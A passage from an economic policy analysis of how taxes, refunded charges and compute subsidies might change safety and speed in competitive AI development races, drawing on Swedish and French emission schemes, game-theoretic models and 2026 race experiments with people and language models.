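Refunding also made a high charge easier to introduce. *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience* (2006) argues that polluters resist less when their net payments are lower. France introduced a nitrogen oxide charge in 1990 and used the money to subsidise cleaner equipment, but set the rate at about 1 percent of Sweden's. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report that the French charge had no measured effect on emissions.

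Sweden's conditions were much more favourable than those of an AI race. No owner had produced more than 12 percent of the scheme's energy, by their 2009 account, so every owner faced at least 88 percent of the charge. The plants were also not competing for a prize for finishing first. So although the Swedish results show that companies respond to a refunded charge when inspectors can measure their emissions, they give little indication of how high the rate would have to be in a race.

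A Swedish state inquiry in 2016–17 examined whether ending the refund would make the charge more effective, and Anthesis' *Slutrapport NOx finansiering* mentions a proposal to return only 60 percent of the money. For most Swedish owners, the smaller refund would hardly change the reward for cleaner combustion, but it would make producing energy more expensive. For three equal AI labs, it would raise the effective charge from 67 to 80 percent of the full rate.

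### France's bonus–malus for cars

Under France's bonus–malus scheme, which began at the turn of 2008, buyers of new cars that emitted no more than 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre received a rebate, usually between €200 and €1,000. Buyers of new cars that emitted more than 160 grams paid between €200 and €2,600.

Buyers responded quickly. Cars in the class that earned a €700 rebate rose from about a fifth of sales at the end of 2007 to almost half by early 2009. But *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation* (D'Haultfoeuille, Givord and Boutin, 2011) estimated that the policy increased total emissions. It compared actual purchases in March to May 2008 with a model of what people would have bought without the policy. The policy lowered the average emissions of new cars by 3.9 percent per kilometre, but it raised sales by 13.2 percent.

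In those three months, the shift to cleaner cars saved about 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Making the additional cars released 232,000 tonnes, and extra driving added about 17,000. Total emissions from private cars, including their manufacture, rose by 1.2 percent.

The researchers also estimated a long-run rise of 9 to 14 percent, but this figure is much less certain. It assumes that the increase in sales lasts until drivers have replaced every car on the road, and it leaves out any cleaner models that manufacturers might develop in response. In a separate calculation, the researchers assumed that manufacturers cut the emissions of all their models by 5 percent and still found an increase.

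A similar scheme for AI could make each system safer while increasing the number of systems in use. If it lowered the risk from each unit of AI use by 3.9 percent and raised use by 13.2 percent, total risk would rise by about 9 percent, assuming risk grew in proportion to use. A rebate on every certified AI service, like the token credit Arbel proposes, could have this effect. A charge on a developer's total risk would be less likely to have it, because the developer would owe more as its systems spread.

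The French evidence is less informative about the race itself, because car buyers were not competing with one another and the study covers too short a period to show whether manufacturers changed their designs. We cannot infer from it whether a lab would delay a powerful model to earn a rebate.

The French scheme also had notches, like China's tax cut for research. A car that emitted 120 grams earned €500 more than one that emitted 121, and many buyers switched to cars only just below a limit. A charge that rose smoothly with measured risk would avoid this.

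France set the rates so that fees would cover rebates, but so many people bought cleaner cars that the scheme cost the state €285 million in 2008. The government cut the rebates in 2010. Some of the money also rewards choices people would have made anyway, as IPP's *The eco bonus malus scheme* notes of subsidies for electric cars. A scheme like Sweden's, which pays refunds only from the charges it collects, cannot run such a deficit, but developers would not know in advance how much they would receive for becoming safer.

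## When cheaper safety leads developers to speed up

Refunds that reward growth weaken a charge on risk because they give developers a reason to expand. Cheaper safety can have a similar effect even if no payment depends on a developer's size. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, and a developer may likewise move faster when its precautions become cheaper or more effective. This response, called offsetting, cancels part of the reduction in risk.

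### A subsidy and a tax that reach the same risk

In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheaper safety makes winning more attractive because the prize is more likely to survive. It also makes extra performance less risky, since a 1 percent fall in safety adds less risk when a developer is already very safe.

In the earlier example with two identical developers, halving the price of safety compute raises each developer's performance compute from 0.69 to 0.78 and lowers the chance of disaster from 19.6 to 16.1 percent. If performance compute had stayed at 0.69, the chance would have fallen to 15.8 percent, so the increase offsets only about 8 percent of the reduction in risk.

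A tax on measured risk, at a rate equal to the prize, also brings the chance of disaster to 16.1 percent. But it lowers performance compute to 0.59, because a developer with a less capable system owes less tax. Both results illustrate the model's equations and are not findings of the paper.

If the measured risk covers every danger, the two policies are equally safe, and the subsidy produces systems about 15 percent more capable. But faster development may create dangers that the measure leaves out. A stronger model may have properties nobody anticipated, and faster progress gives governments less time to prepare.

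Suppose one such danger has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster before any policy, and its hazard grows in proportion to performance compute. Neither the developers nor the assessor knows about it, so it does not affect anyone's choices.

| Policy | Performance compute per developer | Chance of disaster, measured danger only | Chance including the missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 19.6% | 27.7% |
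| Safety compute at half price | 0.78 | 16.1% | 25.5% |
| Tax on measured risk | 0.59 | 16.1% | 23.3% |

The tax now does about twice as much good as the subsidy. The subsidy still lowers total risk, and would raise it only if the danger the measure misses started above about 28 percent. In this example, offsetting reverses the gain only if the measure misses more danger than it captures.

### Labs that do more safety research and race faster

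Offsetting is larger in Gan's model of three racing labs. In this model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later stage of development less dangerous. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. With more knowledge, there is less danger left for a delay to remove, so the labs put more computing power into capability research.

The next table shows what happens when every lab has to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety. Gan reports all the figures except those in the fourth column, which follow from the model's equations.

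| Safety share | Capability research share in the race | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if research had stayed at 50% | Chance under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 46% | 4.1% |

Raising the share of computing power reserved for safety from 5 to 25 percent would have lowered the risk by 29 percentage points if the labs had kept their old pace. But they finish in about 16 months instead of 18, which offsets nearly 8 of those points. They would go even faster if they could, but they already use the other 75 percent for research, leaving none to serve customers.

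Even without offsetting, the risk would be 46 percent, partly because safety research has diminishing returns in the model. Half of the learning requires no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so multiplying the share by five makes knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. The more important reason is that the labs were already moving so quickly. Under the common rule, the same safety share leaves a risk of only 4.1 percent.

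Gan also makes safety research more productive while holding the amount of it fixed. When each month of safety research adds 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old pace. But the labs raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of computing power, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the three productivity improvements that Gan tests, this speedup cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. With the largest improvement, which doubles productivity, the labs reach their limit of 95 percent of computing power for capability research. Without that limit, the speedup would cancel a larger share.

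Some of this extra speed may be reasonable. Labs that chose their pace together would also go faster if safety research became more productive. With the 25 percent improvement, they would raise the share of computing power used for capability research from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, and the risk would still fall from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

These results apply better to a legal requirement or a scientific advance than to a subsidy, because labs in the model do not choose how much safety research to do. Gan fixes the amount because the model's labs earn nothing from customers, so a lab free to choose would move the computing power that serves customers into safety research. Real labs need revenue from customers, which would probably limit both their safety research and their ability to speed up.

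### When better safety research slows the race

Making safety research more productive can also slow a race if that research starts out unproductive enough. At three-quarters of Gan's baseline productivity, waiting adds so little knowledge that the labs put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 89 percent. Raising productivity to the baseline makes waiting more worthwhile, so the labs cut capability research to 50 percent and the risk falls by 14 points. If they had put 50 percent into capability research at both productivity levels, the risk would have fallen by only 11 points.

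The labs race hard both when safety research is nearly useless, because waiting gains them little, and when it is very productive, because they have less need to wait. It is hard to say which case applies to real labs, since Gan chose the baseline productivity to match a forecasting group's judgment about how much one safety policy would reduce risk.

### When a smaller danger ends restraint

In both of these models, the developers are already racing. If developers are instead holding back because racing is dangerous, an improvement in safety could start a race and leave everyone worse off.

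In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh, two firms that start level can keep to the safe pace only if the effective hazard is at least 0.5. Suppose the hazard is constant once a firm gets ahead of safety knowledge.

At a hazard of 0.6, keeping to the safe pace is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing forever is worth 0.385, so both firms can keep to the safe pace. If a new safeguard cuts the hazard by a third, to 0.4, racing is worth 0.417, and either firm would gain by abandoning the safe pace whatever its rival did. If both do so, the chance of disaster in each period rises from zero to 33 percent. If they had already been racing, the same safeguard would have lowered it from 45 to 33 percent.

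Faster progress in safety knowledge has the opposite effect, because firms that can safely advance more quickly gain less by racing. If the safe pace rises from 50 to 70 percent of a firm's top speed, firms can hold back at any hazard of 0.3 or more, so those facing a hazard of 0.4 can do so again.

This gives a government a reason to care which safety work it subsidises. Emergency shutdown systems might mainly make racing less deadly, while research on how to control more capable models might raise the safe pace. A single project could do both. A higher safe pace does not guarantee that firms will keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard rises steadily as capability moves further ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

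### When a subsidy also enlarges the budget

A safety subsidy lowers the price of safety and leaves the developer with more money. Suppose a lab with a fixed budget of $100 million spends $90 million on capability and $10 million on safety. If the government pays half the safety bill, the lab can do the same work for $95 million. The lower price gives the lab a reason to buy more safety (the price effect), but the lab can spend the $5 million it saves on anything, including faster development (the resource effect).

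In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers buy any computing power that is worth its price, so an unconditional grant would not change what they buy and the resource effect does not arise. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide fixed resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each firm more resources always makes artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe once it arrives depends on how many firms are racing.

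The cutoff is the number of firms at which achieving AGI has an expected value of zero for each firm. Below the cutoff, the expected value is positive and extra resources lower the risk of catastrophe. Above it, extra resources raise the risk, and the expected value is negative because each firm has a smaller chance of winning the prize but is still exposed to a catastrophe at any firm. Firms race anyway because dropping out would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by another firm.

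A simpler race, with equations that are not the paper's, shows why the effect can change direction at this point. Each firm puts a share *z* of its resources into speed, and *z* is also the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. The winner gets *V* if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm *D*. Each firm's best choice is

*z* = (*V* − *U*)/[2(*V* + *D*)]

where *U* is the value of a firm's place in the race before anyone has won. The end of the race uses up that value, so a firm with a higher *U* has less reason to hurry. More resources bring AGI closer, which raises *U* if AGI is worth having on average and lowers it if it is not. Firms therefore become more careful in the first case and less careful in the second. The cutoff in this simpler race is 2 + *V*/*D* firms, or four if a catastrophe costs each firm half as much as the prize is worth.

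In one numerical example with a cutoff of four, giving each firm five times the resources lowers the risk from 31 to 28 percent with two firms and raises it from 36 to 37 percent with eight. AGI arrives about five times as fast in both cases. If faster arrival carries dangers that these percentages don't include, extra resources could do harm even with few firms.

The resource effect of a modest tax credit would be small. The 25 percent credit in the earlier example would give the labs $500 million a year, or 0.5 percent of their capability budget. The effect would matter more for a subsidy that paid most of a lab's safety costs. A government could cancel the effect by charging each lab a fixed fee equal to the subsidy on its past safety work. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's creators, suggested instead limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain (University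 of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

### Adding a charge on speed

If developers are already racing and the safety measure captures most of the danger, speeding up will probably offset only part of the gain from cheaper safety. It could outweigh the gain if fear of disaster was holding developers back, or if going faster creates large dangers that nobody measures. A subsidy that mostly adds to the budgets of many competing firms could also raise the risk. A charge on speed protects against all of these effects, though the size of the charge needed varies greatly.

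In the two-developer example, a tax of about 15 percent on performance compute would keep the developers at their original performance when the price of safety compute halves. The chance of disaster would fall to 15.8 percent, and the tax would raise about a fifth of what the subsidy costs. Combining the half-price safety compute with the tax on measured risk would lower the chance of disaster further, to 13.3 percent. Performance compute would stay almost unchanged at 0.70, and the tax would raise about nine-tenths of what the subsidy costs. The government would still have to identify safety compute to pay the subsidy.

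In Gan's model, with a 25 percent safety share, a tax of about 0.3 times a lab's expected earnings per unit of cumulative hazard would cancel the offset by keeping research at 50 percent of computing power, but the risk would still be 46 percent. The corrective tax of twice a lab's expected earnings would lower the risk to about 24 percent, compared with 33 percent without the extra safety research.

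A government could also control where the extra safety compute comes from. Racing labs take it from customers, and then take more to speed up. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. If customers kept the 45 percent they have in Gan's baseline and safety got 25 percent, 30 percent would remain for capability research. Gan's equations then give a risk of about 36 percent, compared with 54 percent when the labs choose freely.

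Slower capability research also makes customers wait longer for better models. In a companion paper, Gan studies a regulator that sets a single lab's spending directly and limits how much service customers can lose. Moving computing power from customers to safety, most of it early, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent without changing when new capabilities arrive. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point, even under the best rule tested. With a strict limit on what customers can lose, a charge on speed may therefore be useful mainly for keeping labs from speeding up. Slowing them much below their original pace would require customers to give up more.

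If firms were holding back before safety improved, a small charge may be enough to keep them holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the new safeguard lowers the hazard from 0.6 to 0.4, charging a firm 4 percent of its profits while it is ahead of safety knowledge would make restraint possible again. Ruling out constant racing would require a 20 percent charge, up from 13 percent before the safeguard.

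## Subsidising one developer and not its rivals

The safety subsidies discussed so far were open to every developer. A government could instead support just one, perhaps by paying half of its computing bill, in the hope that a careful or especially capable company will win the race. Cloud providers already charge some customers less than others, and Jensen and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example. A tax credit that only profitable companies can use also favours some developers over others.

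Three of the four claims in the Jensen paper concern subsidies to one developer but not its rivals. Such a subsidy lowers the price of all the recipient's compute, so the recipient can spend the savings on performance, safety or both. How the rival responds often determines whether the subsidy makes a disaster more or less likely.

### A small lead and an overwhelming one

Claim 2 of the paper is that a government can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as it likes by making one developer's compute cheap enough. With a large enough advantage, the recipient is almost certain to win, so it gains little from more performance and can spend heavily on safety. The claim requires that each developer would lose something beyond the prize in a disaster (*d* > 0), because otherwise a rival with almost no chance of winning would have almost nothing to lose.

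A modest subsidy can raise the risk instead. If more capable systems are much harder to make safe, the recipient uses its cheaper compute to build a more dangerous system. Its rival falls behind but can still win. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* warns that a small advantage can be especially bad for safety, because a developer only slightly behind may give up safety to catch up.

The table applies the model to the earlier example of two identical developers, with the safety–performance tradeoff θ at 1.5 and only one developer getting the discount. These figures, like the others calculated for this section, illustrate the model's equations and are not results from the paper.

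| Discount on one developer's compute | Chance of disaster | Cost to the government, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 13.7% | 8% |
| 90% | 12.9% | 61% |
| 99% | 10.1% | 444% |

With the 50 percent discount, both developers become slightly less safe, and the risk rises a little. Much larger discounts bring only a small benefit. At 99 percent, the government would spend more than four times what the race is worth to the winner, and the chance of disaster would still be one in ten. Claim 2 describes what happens as the price approaches zero, and a government might run out of money long before the risk became negligible.

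If θ is 0.5, cheaper compute makes the recipient safer, so the 50 percent discount lowers the chance of disaster from 19.6 to 18.6 percent, even though the rival still becomes slightly less safe.

Other work also suggests that close races are more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states competing over a dangerous military technology. In their model, states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which used human players, found in an exploratory analysis that participants tended to take more risks when they were behind.

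### Helping the more productive developer

Suppose one developer gets more performance than its rival from the same amount of compute. Claim 3 is that subsidising the stronger developer is better than subsidising the weaker one if θ is high enough. When θ is high, both developers are reluctant to spend much on safety, and a wider lead takes some pressure off the stronger one. Subsidising the weaker one would narrow the lead and intensify the race.

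In the example with θ at 1.5, if one developer is twice as productive as the other, the chance of disaster is about 15.3 percent without a subsidy. Half-price compute for the more productive developer lowers it to 14.9 percent, while half-price compute for the less productive one raises it to 15.9 percent. At higher values of θ, Jensen and colleagues find that the best policy is to subsidise neither.

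When θ is low, the advice reverses, and a subsidy that narrows the gap between the developers is better than one that widens it. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety even when they are closely matched, and the main danger is that the weaker one will invest less in safety if it falls further behind.

This reversal depends on the assumption that any developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, helping the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1. That covers every case in which capable systems are harder to make safe, and some in which they are easier. A weaker developer that neglects safety matters less here, because it can cause a disaster only if it wins.

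### When a developer thinks safety is difficult

In the Jensen model, whether a government should support the more safety-conscious developer depends partly on why that developer is cautious.

Claim 4 concerns developers that disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, which in the model means they have different beliefs about *A*, the productivity of safety spending. If the true value of *A* is 10 but one developer believes it is 100, that developer will overestimate its odds of avoiding a disaster by a factor of ten. For example, if it thinks the odds are 50 to 1 when they are 5 to 1, it believes it has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster when the true chance is 17 percent.

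If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart, subsidising the one that thinks safety is hard is always better than giving the same subsidy to its overconfident rival. The overconfident developer sees little reason to buy more safety, however cheap compute becomes, so a subsidy would mostly help it win, which is the dangerous outcome. Subsidising the more cautious developer makes that outcome less likely.

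When the beliefs are closer together, subsidising the overconfident developer can be safer. The claim also fails if any developer can cause a disaster, because the overconfident one is then dangerous even if it loses. Falling behind may lead it to take even more risk.

### When a developer fears disaster more

A developer may also be cautious because it expects to lose more in a disaster (a higher *d*). *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a blog post by Jensen, finds that raising one developer's *d* makes both developers safer. The cautious one spends more on safety, and its rival does not have to compete as hard.

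Subsidising the more cautious developer makes it a stronger competitor. Its rival must then cut safety precautions or accept a smaller chance of winning, and because the rival fears disaster less, it is more willing to cut them. If the rival receives the subsidy instead, it feels less pressure to race, and the cautious developer is reluctant to cut precautions to keep up. The government may therefore reduce risk more by subsidising the less cautious developer.

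The worked example shows this effect on a small scale. Suppose θ is 0.5 and one developer would lose 2 in a disaster while the other would lose 1. Without a subsidy, the chance of disaster is 18.0 percent. Half-price compute lowers it to 17.3 percent if the cautious developer gets it, and to 16.8 percent if the other one does.

When the cautious developer gets the subsidy, its rival's odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 8.7 to 8.6. When the less cautious developer gets it, the cautious one's odds stay at about 10.7. Most of the difference in this example, though, arises because the less cautious developer has more danger to remove. The subsidy lowers its chance of causing a disaster from 10.3 to 9.0 percent, but would lower the cautious developer's only from 8.6 to 7.6 percent.

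Jensen and colleagues give no simple rule for this kind of caution. When any developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, helping the cautious one is worse. At higher values of θ, helping it can be better, especially if safety is productive (a high *A*), performance is expensive to produce, or compute is already costly. In one of the paper's examples, making safety spending ten times as productive and performance spending half as productive reversed the result at high θ. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the cautious developer can also be better when θ is near zero, provided safety responds weakly to extra compute and performance responds strongly.

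The blog post reaches a similar conclusion about taxes. If a government has to charge one developer more for compute, it should usually charge the cautious one more, because that developer will protect its safety spending better than its rival would. This holds even if the cautious developer is also better at making systems safe. But if it is better at producing performance, it should pay less than its rival when θ is in a middle range, which shrinks as the difference in caution grows.

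These two definitions do not cover every kind of safety-conscious developer. A developer that cared only about safety would not sacrifice it to win, so the results would not apply to it. A developer that is merely sure its own system is safer than its rival's may be more dangerous, because in Tan's model that belief is a reason to deploy first.

### Commitments to be careful

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious developer may do more good by binding itself to go slowly than by accepting money that helps it compete (UChicago Harris, 2026). If one firm can convince its rivals that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too. A publicly supported AI project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect.

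In Gan's model, how rivals respond when a lab slows down depends on the size of the prize. When one of three equal labs slows slightly, the other two also slow if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. A government that funded a cautious project would therefore need some idea of how much winning is worth to the other labs.

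### Support that pays only for safety

A government could also limit the support to safety work that an outsider has verified. Jensen and colleagues did not study this case, so the following is reasoning from their equations and not a published result.

A discount on safety compute gives the recipient much less of a competitive advantage than a discount on all compute. With identical developers and θ at 0.5, halving the price of all compute raises the recipient's chance of winning from 50 to 59 percent. Halving the price of safety compute alone raises it only to 51 percent, so the rival has little to catch up on. The table shows the chance of disaster in each case.

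| Recipient of the discount | No subsidy | All compute at half price | Only safety compute at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two identical developers, θ = 0.5 | 19.6% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| One of two identical developers, θ = 1.5 | 13.5% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| The developer that fears disaster more, θ = 0.5 | 18.0% | 17.3% | 16.6% |
| Its less cautious rival, θ = 0.5 | 18.0% | 16.8% | 16.2% |

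The restricted subsidy lowers the risk in every row, including the one where the general subsidy raises it. It also costs less, with the government spending about 5 percent of the prize in the first row, compared with 13 percent for the general subsidy. In the last two rows, the less cautious developer is still the better one to subsidise, so the government still has to work out which developer to help, but a poor choice does less harm.

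Under the restriction, the subsidy also no longer drives the rival out of contention, so it cannot bring risk close to zero as in Claim 2. Even if the recipient's safety compute were free and its systems became perfectly safe, the chance of disaster in the first example would remain about 10 percent, all of it from the rival.

If the recipient could relabel performance work as safety work, however, the restricted subsidy would turn back into a general one.

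### Choosing a winner

The model assumes that the government knows how productive each developer is and what each believes about the danger. In practice, companies would have reason to claim to be whichever type qualified for the subsidy. The government would also need to know roughly how large θ is and whether a losing developer can cause a disaster, since either can reverse the advice. A mistake could lead it to subsidise the developer whose success makes the race more dangerous.

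The effects of a subsidy might also be hard to undo. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several ways an early lead in AI can grow: more users generate more data to improve the model, better internal models help a lab build the next one faster, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits. A few years of cheap compute could therefore leave one company dominant long after the support ended. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government action to slow AI have a related fear, that it would mainly protect established firms and their profits.

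A dominant company might not become as careful as Claim 2 predicts, either. In the Jensen model, the prize is fixed, so once a developer has beaten its rivals, more performance earns it nothing. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim is not strictly true if developers value performance for its own sake or want advanced AI sooner. A real company with no serious rival could still earn more from a more capable system. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's profits grow with its own capability, even a leading firm may develop beyond what safety knowledge can support before it pauses.

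A government could also reward a developer for staying out of the dangerous part of the race. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the trailing competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when technological leadership is very valuable, it works only for some sizes of lead.

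If a subsidy covers only safety work, the government may not need to choose between developers. In the example with identical developers and θ at 0.5, halving the price of safety compute for one developer lowers the chance of disaster by 1.7 percentage points. Halving it for both lowers the chance by 3.5 points at about twice the cost. Subsidising both therefore achieves about the same reduction per unit of spending, without giving either developer a lead.

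## How people and AI models respond in simulated races

In formal models of AI races, developers usually respond to prices in whatever way earns them the most. Two studies from the summer of 2026 examined how people and language models played a simple version of the race. Neither tested a tax or subsidy, but both varied the danger a player faced by moving fast, and that danger works somewhat like a price on unsafe conduct.

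### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, adapts the race game from Han's earlier work. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished.

Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant. As in the earlier game, both chose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time in every round, and an unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1. It also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

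A winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything, including the points earned along the way. If every move had been unsafe, the chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. If half the moves had been unsafe, the chance was half as large. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

### The risk as a price

In an average race of nine rounds, two players who always play safe earn 59 points each, but a player who always plays safe against a rival who always plays unsafe earns 5.4. The table shows what a player would earn by always playing unsafe, according to the paper's formulas, and how often participants made unsafe moves after the first round.

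| Maximum risk | Always unsafe, against a safe rival | Always unsafe, against an unsafe rival | Participants' unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 49 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 12 | 7 | 56.4% |

Participants chose unsafe moves more than half the time even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. The researchers originally planned to compare only the 60 and 90 percent groups, found no significant difference between them, and added the 10 percent group later.

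If we treat the risk as the price of an unsafe move, we can infer from the results how strongly participants responded to price, although the experiment was not designed to measure this. Between the lowest and highest risk, the price rose ninefold and the share of unsafe moves fell by about an eighth, or roughly 4 percent each time the price doubled.

The fall is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for paired players' influence on each other, and the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 3. Even a 15-point fall would be a drop of only about 8 percent for each doubling. The groups also took part at different times and had different mixes of nationalities, although the analysis adjusts for nationality.

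The payoffs help explain why the highest price had so little effect. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, always playing unsafe earns more than always playing safe, whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 percent, safe play earns more against a safe rival, but unsafe play still earns more against an unsafe one. If players must choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe, it is then an equilibrium for both to play safe or for both to play unsafe, as it was with the charge of 17 in the race between companies A and B.

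Players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which made safety harder to sustain. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent risk of losing everything and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to 99 points.

The 4 percent figure is not a forecast of how developers would respond to a tax, because a charge they were certain to pay could have a different effect. A tax would fall on everyone who made an unsafe move, whereas in this game a player who expected to lose could make unsafe moves for free. People may also react differently to a chance of losing everything than to a fixed payment with the same average cost.

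### Responding to a rival

Participants responded more clearly to their rivals than to the level of risk. The odds that a participant would make an unsafe move were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices in the race.

The evidence that falling behind led participants to take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but this result is statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimated effect is reversed, and participants who were ahead were more likely to make another unsafe move.

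These findings about rivals and race position come from exploratory analyses and do not prove that one player's move caused the other's. But if players do copy each other, a charge that makes one developer more careful could also make its rivals more careful.

Other research suggests that professionals also take more risks when they fall behind. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they could see a ranking, even without a prize for coming first, while students did so only when there was a prize.

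### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven language models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe moves was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human rate of 56 percent. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

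The models also differed in how they responded to the risk. The table gives the share of unsafe moves for the five models with published figures at each level. The last column uses the same price calculation as before.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk | Change in unsafe moves per doubling of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (after round one) | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +5% |
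| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −11% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −9% |

Each figure for a model comes from only ten races, so the small changes for the two OpenAI models may be due to chance. The Gemini models responded more strongly than people did, but they still made unsafe moves most of the time at the highest risk.

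Claude Opus 5 had the most extreme response to risk, playing unsafe almost every time at the lowest level and almost never at the highest. Its overall rate was 33 percent, so it must have played safe almost every time at the middle level too. A small change in price might therefore have no effect on such a model or change its behaviour completely. Playing against a copy of itself probably made it easier for both sides to stay safe, an advantage that two companies using different models would not have.

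People varied much more than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human participants. Every Claude Opus 5 sequence and 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into two patterns that began with both players choosing safe moves. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half of its sequences matched none of the patterns. Its average was close to the human average, but its choices did not depend on the rival's last move the way people's did.

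Instructions could change a model's behaviour more than the level of risk did. The researchers told some models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The 98-point increase was in GPT-5.4-nano, whose unsafe play changed by only 1 point when the actual risk rose ninefold. If companies used such models to help make decisions, the instructions they gave the models could affect those decisions more than a tax would.

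Some of the responses may also reflect confusion about the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the expected payoff correctly only 17 percent. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test, so we do not know how well they understood the price they faced.

### Races with more companies

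Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, but only with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Number of companies | GPT-5-nano, unsafe moves | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe moves much more often in these races than in the two-player game, but more than the number of rivals had changed. Companies share 4 points of revenue per round however many there are, so after paying for precautions, two careful companies earn 1 point each per round, while five lose 0.2 each. The larger races also used longer prompts. The results cannot separate the effect of having more rivals from these other changes, or show how a larger group of human players would behave.

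### From players to companies

In the human experiment, many people took large private risks in a race even though the prize was only £2, but this result cannot establish how a company would act with billions of dollars at stake.

Higher stakes would not necessarily make decisions more rational. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on four common errors of reasoning. Very high payments made the students take 40 percent longer to answer but improved their answers only slightly, if at all. The tests were not races, however, and a company can hire experts to work out what a tax would cost it.

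Companies also make major decisions in groups. In Sheremeta and Zhang's contest experiment, *Can Groups Solve the Problem of Over-Bidding in Contests?*, groups bid 25 percent less than individuals, and their bids varied less. A board might race less aggressively than one person would. But a board answers to investors, who may push it to go faster, and neither of the 2026 studies included investors.

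Both studies also leave out harm to the public. A player's unsafe moves could destroy only that player's earnings, so neither study tests whether developers would become more careful if a tax made them pay for harm to others.

### Testing a tax, a subsidy and a levy

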